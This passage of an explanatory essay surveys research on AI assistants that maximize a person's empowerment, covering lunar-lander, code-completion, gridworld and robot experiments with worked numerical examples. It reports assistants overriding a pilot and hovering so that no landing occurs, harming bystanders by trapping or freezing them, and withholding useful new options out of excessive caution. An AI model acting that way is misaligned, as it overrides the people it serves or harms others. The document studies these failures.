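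Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each assistant. They landed 33% of the time with the empowerment bonus and 17% without it. With the bonus, they also rated the game as easier and their own control as higher, but the difference in control ratings was not significant after correction for the number of questions.

When c, the weight on empowerment, was too high, the assistant overrode the pilot and hovered, sometimes preventing any landing. Hovering probably did offer more empowerment, because a hovering lander can still reach many positions and a landed one can reach few. Even perfect estimates would not have prevented this failure. The researchers avoided it by adding a reward for landing and giving empowerment a small weight, which they chose by counting landings. An assistant that doesn't know what a person wants can't choose the weight this way, because it doesn't know which outcomes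 to count.

### Finishing a programmer's code

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies effective empowerment to language models that suggest code. Its method, Empower, trains an assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

The training data were 4,138 programming problems, each with one attempted solution by a language model. For a random point in each solution, Empower finds the longest continuation that satisfies

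−log₂ (probability of the continuation) < η

A second language model supplies the probability, and the assistant learns to suggest that continuation. The left side is the text's surprise in bits. The average surprise over what people might write is the entropy, which is an upper limit on the information their writing can carry about the future. Typing predictable text therefore gives the programmer little empowerment, so the assistant can write it without taking away much choice.

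The threshold η sets how cautious the assistant is. In simulations, the researchers set it to 0.32, which requires the continuation to have a probability of at least 80%. In the trial with people, they set it to 4, which requires only 6%. They chose the higher value after people in a pilot study tended to prefer it. A setting that suits a simulated programmer may therefore be far too cautious for a real one.

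This caution concerns the programmer's choices, not errors in the estimate. If the model gives a continuation a 95% probability but programmers write it only 60% of the time, Empower would still treat it as predictable at a threshold of 0.32. An uncertainty penalty could catch this error if several models disagreed about the probability, but Empower uses only one model.

Empower also introduces a selection error by estimating entropy from a single continuation. Suppose programmers continue one way 90% of the time and another way 10% of the time, so the entropy is 0.47 bits. The estimate is 0.15 bits from the common continuation and 3.32 bits from the rare one. With the threshold η at 0.32, Empower includes the common continuation and rejects the rare one. It therefore keeps continuations whose estimates are too low and understates how much choice the assistant takes over. Ellis and colleagues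 call the estimate rough but do not measure this effect.

They tested the assistants on 554 programming problems, with a language model playing the programmer. On average, Empower raised the success rate by 192% over an assistant trained on ordinary continuations. It also did best on a measure that reduces the credit for a correct program by the effort involved:

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

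A token is a short piece of text. A correct program that required the programmer to read 1,000 tokens of suggestions and write 200 would score 0.82.

In the trial with people, 18 programmers used Empower and an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Fourteen said they would rather use Empower (the reported p-value of 0.015 is one-sided, and a two-sided test gives 0.031). The programmers accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's, and later deleted less of the text they had accepted from Empower.

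Empower made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the other assistant. This works out to roughly 17 accepted suggestions per person with Empower and 21 with the other assistant. Empower's suggestions were also about half as long, so the programmers seem to have preferred an assistant that did less. The trial did not compare different values of η, so it doesn't show how much of the preference came from caution.

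### Gains for one person at another's expense

An assistant can estimate its user's empowerment perfectly and still reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this with Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated 5 × 5 rooms containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that moves boxes. They trained some assistants to maximize the user's effective empowerment three steps ahead, and others to infer the user's goal and help reach it. They compared the bystander's empowerment under each trained assistant with its level under an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often the trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment, with 100 room layouts in each row.

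| What the assistant can do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Any reduction, however small, meets the definition. If the researchers classified the layouts in this way, sampling noise would produce rates near 50% even for an assistant that had no effect on the bystander. The figures near 50% are therefore weak evidence of harm, while 96% is strong evidence. In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. In another, the assistant left a box that trapped the bystander in a corner, because the user never needed that corner.

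Yang and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for harm to the bystander. A trade-off is an action that helps the user and lowers the bystander's long-term empowerment by at least δ bits. The bystander loses overall if ηδ > ε, where η is how many more trade-offs the assistant takes than the random one does, weighted by how soon they occur, and ε is the most the bystander gains from everything else. For example, if η is 5 and δ is 0.2 bits, the bystander loses overall when the other gains are below 1 bit.

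The harm to the bystander in this condition does not depend on noise, and a lower confidence bound on the user's empowerment would leave the bystander out just as the original estimate did. Yang and colleagues instead added the bystander's empowerment to the objective. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, this change raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user achieved significantly less than with the original assistant.

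### Counting goals and choosing softly

Heitzig and Potham give the most explicit argument for limiting maximization because of error. Their score for one person, described earlier, has the form

I = log₂ (sum of C² over all possible goals)

where C is the discounted probability that the person reaches a goal. They allow other exponents above 1 but argue that 2 is a natural choice. It rewards reliability. Suppose a person has two buttons, each of which reaches a different goal with certainty. The sum is 2 and I is 1 bit. If each button instead leads to one of two goals by the toss of a coin, with four goals in all, the sum is 4 × 0.25 = 1 and I is 0. Channel capacity is 1 bit in both cases.

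For several people, the combined score is

P = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−ξI) over people)

where ξ sets how strongly the score favours the least powerful. With ξ at 1, two people with 2 bits each give a score of 1, while one with 4 bits and one with none give −0.09. Errors about the least powerful person therefore matter most. If two people have 5 bits and 1 bit, overestimating the first by 1 bit raises the score by 0.04, and overestimating the second by 1 bit raises it by 0.92.

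The score also depends on chance and on future power. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to a state worth 3 bits or one worth 1 bit of long-term power. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives −log₂ (½ × 2⁻³ + ½ × 2⁻¹) = 1.68 bits, less than the average of 2. The formula lowers the score for variable outcomes even when the assistant knows the odds exactly, so it doesn't specifically penalize uncertainty about the model. If an overconfident model predicts 2 bits for certain from a single observation, the action scores a full 2 bits. The designers could add pessimism about the model by including several rival models in the average, but the method as described plans with one given model.

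Having scored each action by a value Q in bits, the assistant chooses with

probability of an action ∝ 2^(βQ)

Each extra bit multiplies the odds by 2^β, so at β = 1 a one-bit lead gives odds of 2 to 1. A high β exposes the person to actions that only seem empowering, which is why Heitzig and Potham keep it finite. But a low β leads the assistant to take actions that are disempowering by its own metric.

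Their formula for menu size shows how much a wrong model can matter. If a person sometimes picks the wrong item, the best number of items is about e^b − 1, where b measures how reliably the person chooses. Suppose the true b is 2 but the model assumes 3. The best menu has about 6 items, but the assistant offers 19. Without discounting, it estimates the person's power at 2.40 bits, when the true value is 0.69. A 6-item menu would have given the person 1.09 bits. Soft choice reduces this error only slightly. The assistant estimates that the longer menu is better by 0.46 bits, so it favours that menu by odds of about 1.4 to 1 at β = 1 and would still favour it at any other positive β.

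A small example shows the effect of β when errors are random. An assistant can unlock a door, which gives a person 2 bits of empowerment, hand over a gadget, which gives 1.5, or wait, which gives none. Its estimates for the door and for waiting are exact. Its estimate for the gadget is 1 bit too high half the time and 1 bit too low the other half. The averages, in bits, are as follows.

| β | Reported | True | Selection overestimate |
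|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (greedy) | 2.25 | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2.18 | 1.79 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 2.01 | 1.74 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 1.56 | 0.16 |
| 0 (all actions equally likely) | 1.17 | 1.17 | 0.00 |

At β = 4, soft choice gives the person slightly more control than greedy selection, because it sometimes picks the door when the gadget is overrated. At β = 1, it removes about two thirds of the overestimate but lowers true empowerment by 0.19 bits. Subtracting 1 bit from the gadget's estimate would do better than any β in the table, because the assistant would always unlock the door, which gives 2 bits with no overestimate. Soft choice can't match this because it doesn't account for which estimate is noisy.

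The result also depends on the number of useless actions. With 100 useless actions instead of one, greedy selection still gives 1.75 bits, but selection at β = 4 falls from 1.79 bits to 1.46. The assistant rarely picks any particular useless action, but it picks one of the 100 a sixth of the time. A value of β that works in a small simulated room may therefore be too low for a home.

Heitzig and Potham tested an earlier version in 2025. A robot shared a gridworld with a simulated person stuck behind a locked door, and the robot did not know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The robot used a related rule for random choice, with β rising from 1 to 5 during training. The reported experiment used only this schedule, so it doesn't show whether soft choice reduced any overestimate or changed how much the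 robot helped. The 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves large-scale estimation and experiments to later work.

### One setting for different scales

The best β also varies from one situation to another. If two options offer 3 bits and 2 bits, β = 1 gives odds of 2 to 1. If they offer 0.3 and 0.2 bits, the same β gives odds of only 1.07 to 1. Raising β to 10 gives odds of 2 to 1 in the second case but 1,024 to 1 in the first.

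*Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (Kobayashi, 2026) addresses this problem for robots that use their own empowerment to explore. The robot draws N actions from a policy trained for its task, then picks among them by estimated empowerment. The scale of empowerment changes from state to state, so Kobayashi divides each estimate by the average over the N actions. Both pairs above then become 1.2 and 0.8, and the robot treats them alike.

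A separate setting, α, controls how selective the robot is. At zero, the rule is an ordinary softmax. Above zero, it gives poor options a probability of zero, and below zero, it makes the probabilities more even. In the earlier example, when the gadget is estimated at 2.5 bits, the three estimates become 1.33 for the door, 1.67 for the gadget and 0 for waiting. With α at 1, the robot would choose the door a third of the time and the gadget two thirds of the time, and would never wait.

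Rescaling creates its own problems for an assistant. If every estimate has noise of 0.1 bits, a lead of 1 bit is almost certainly real, while a lead of 0.1 bits may well be chance. Dividing by the average hides this difference, but dividing the lead by its standard error would keep it. The average also depends on which options are on the list. In the same example, replacing the single useless action with 100 useless actions raises the softmax odds for the gadget over the door from 1.4:1 to more than 80,000:1. Drawing the options from a sensible policy, as Kobayashi does, makes such a distortion less likely. Scores with an unknown additive constant, such as those from ESR, can't be rescaled this way, because the constant changes the average.

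In Kobayashi's experiments, no single setting was best for every task. Ignoring empowerment worked well for balancing a pole, where the robot already started in a good position. Always taking the option with the highest empowerment worked well for moving a point to a target that the robot first had to find. In three harder tasks with simulated walking and running robots, the rescaled softmax did poorly overall, though a version that drew a new α for each episode ranked first in one of these tasks and second in another. Kobayashi measured task rewards but not the accuracy of the chosen estimates.

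An inflated estimate could also help these robots, because trying an overrated action supplied data that corrected the model. Kobayashi notes that model errors may attract the robot to such actions. An assistant that makes the same mistake with a person may also learn from it, but the person suffers the consequences.

### New options for a person

The options that could add most to a person's control are often the ones an assistant knows least about, such as a new tool, an unfamiliar route or a skill the person has never tried. An assistant that penalizes uncertainty will therefore tend to withhold them. *AvE* and Heitzig and Potham's gridworld did not test this, because the assistants could practise in simulation as often as they needed. Even without a penalty, Empower saves typing but rarely introduces a new approach, because it learns to write what the programmer would probably have written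 anyway.

Suppose a person's current aid gives 1.5 bits of empowerment, and a new one gives either 1 bit or 2.5, with equal probability. The new aid averages 1.75 bits with a standard deviation of 0.75. Subtracting one standard deviation lowers its score to 1.0, so the assistant withholds it, and the person loses an average of 0.25 bits. If the assistant could find out which value is right before choosing, the person would average 2.0 bits. Because the assistant never offers the new aid, it gets no data that would shrink the penalty, so the loss recurs every day.

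*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) deliberately accepts this effect, using pessimism "to discourage novelty". Its agent applies the worst-case rule to the most probable models of the world, including enough of them for their combined probability to reach a chosen threshold. A higher threshold includes less likely disasters, such as the locking doors in the earlier example, and so makes the agent more cautious. The agent can also defer to a mentor instead of refusing everything unfamiliar.

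As with the half-trained decoder, an estimate can start too low for a new option. *Empowerment* (2013) points out that this happens when a model represents uncertainty about what actions do as noise in their results. For example, a device might have four buttons that reliably produce four different results, but the assistant doesn't know which button does what. If it averages over all 24 possible arrangements, every button seems to produce each result a quarter of the time, so the empowerment estimate is zero. Under each separate arrangement, empowerment is 2 bits. The assistant should therefore calculate empowerment under each arrangement before combining the answers. An ensemble penalty or a worst-case rule would then leave the estimate at 2 bits, because empowerment is the same under every arrangement.

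Whether 2 bits is the right answer depends on whether the person knows what the buttons do. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, which the environment would allow in principle, from subjective empowerment, which follows from an agent's beliefs, and uses "true empowerment" for what the agent can actually do. If the person knows what the buttons do, the assistant's ignorance doesn't matter. Otherwise, the device offers little usable control until someone labels the buttons or the person tries them.

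An older method raises uncertain estimates instead of lowering them. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012), an agent learns a model of its surroundings and moves the empowerment estimate for a poorly known state toward the highest possible value. With four actions for one step, the maximum is 2 bits, so an estimate of 0.5 with uncertainty halfway along its scale becomes 1.25. This method comes closer to correcting empowerment estimates than anything in the trials with people, but its agent acts for itself and gains from exploring. An assistant with the same bonus would favour new options for a person whether or not the person wanted to test them.

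Gathering data deliberately is often better than applying either an uncertainty penalty or a bonus. Suppose a new aid gives either 0 or 2.5 bits, with equal probability. Its average is only 1.25, so even an assistant with a correct prior would keep the current aid, which gives 1.5, if the choice were permanent. But if the person can try the new aid for a day and go back, they lose an average of 0.25 bits that day. Afterwards they keep the better aid and average 2.0 bits, a gain of 0.5 every day. *Active Inference* makes the related argument that actions that reduce uncertainty lead to higher empowerment. However, an assistant's estimate may rise after learning only because its model has improved, while the person has no more control than before.

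An assistant that uses soft choice gathers some data by accident. With the lower confidence bounds in the first example, the current aid scores 1.5 and the new one 1.0. At β = 4, the assistant offers the new aid 20% of the time, so it eventually learns how good that aid is. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper gives improving the world model as one reason for keeping β finite. Random offers are a poor way to gather data when a mistake is hard to undo, because the odds depend only on the scores, not on whether the person can go back.

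In that case the assistant can ask first. If the person can predict with 80% accuracy whether the new aid in the earlier example will give 1 bit or 2.5, they average 1.85 bits when the assistant follows their answer. They average 1.75 bits if it always gives the new aid and 1.5 if it always withholds it. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the interruption reduces their empowerment by less than 0.1 bits. Ellis and colleagues designed Empower to avoid such questions because they can break a programmer's concentration.

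Heitzig and Potham's theory also gives the assistant a reason to ask, though it is to catch the person's mistakes rather than its own. They consider a person who makes a wrong choice 10% of the time and loses 1% of a goal's value with each step of delay. If the assistant obeys at once, the person's discounted chance of getting what they wanted is 0.89. Asking for one confirmation raises it to 0.964, but asking for a second lowers it to 0.958. If the option is unfamiliar, asking could also tell the assistant whether the person can use it, which would improve the estimate.
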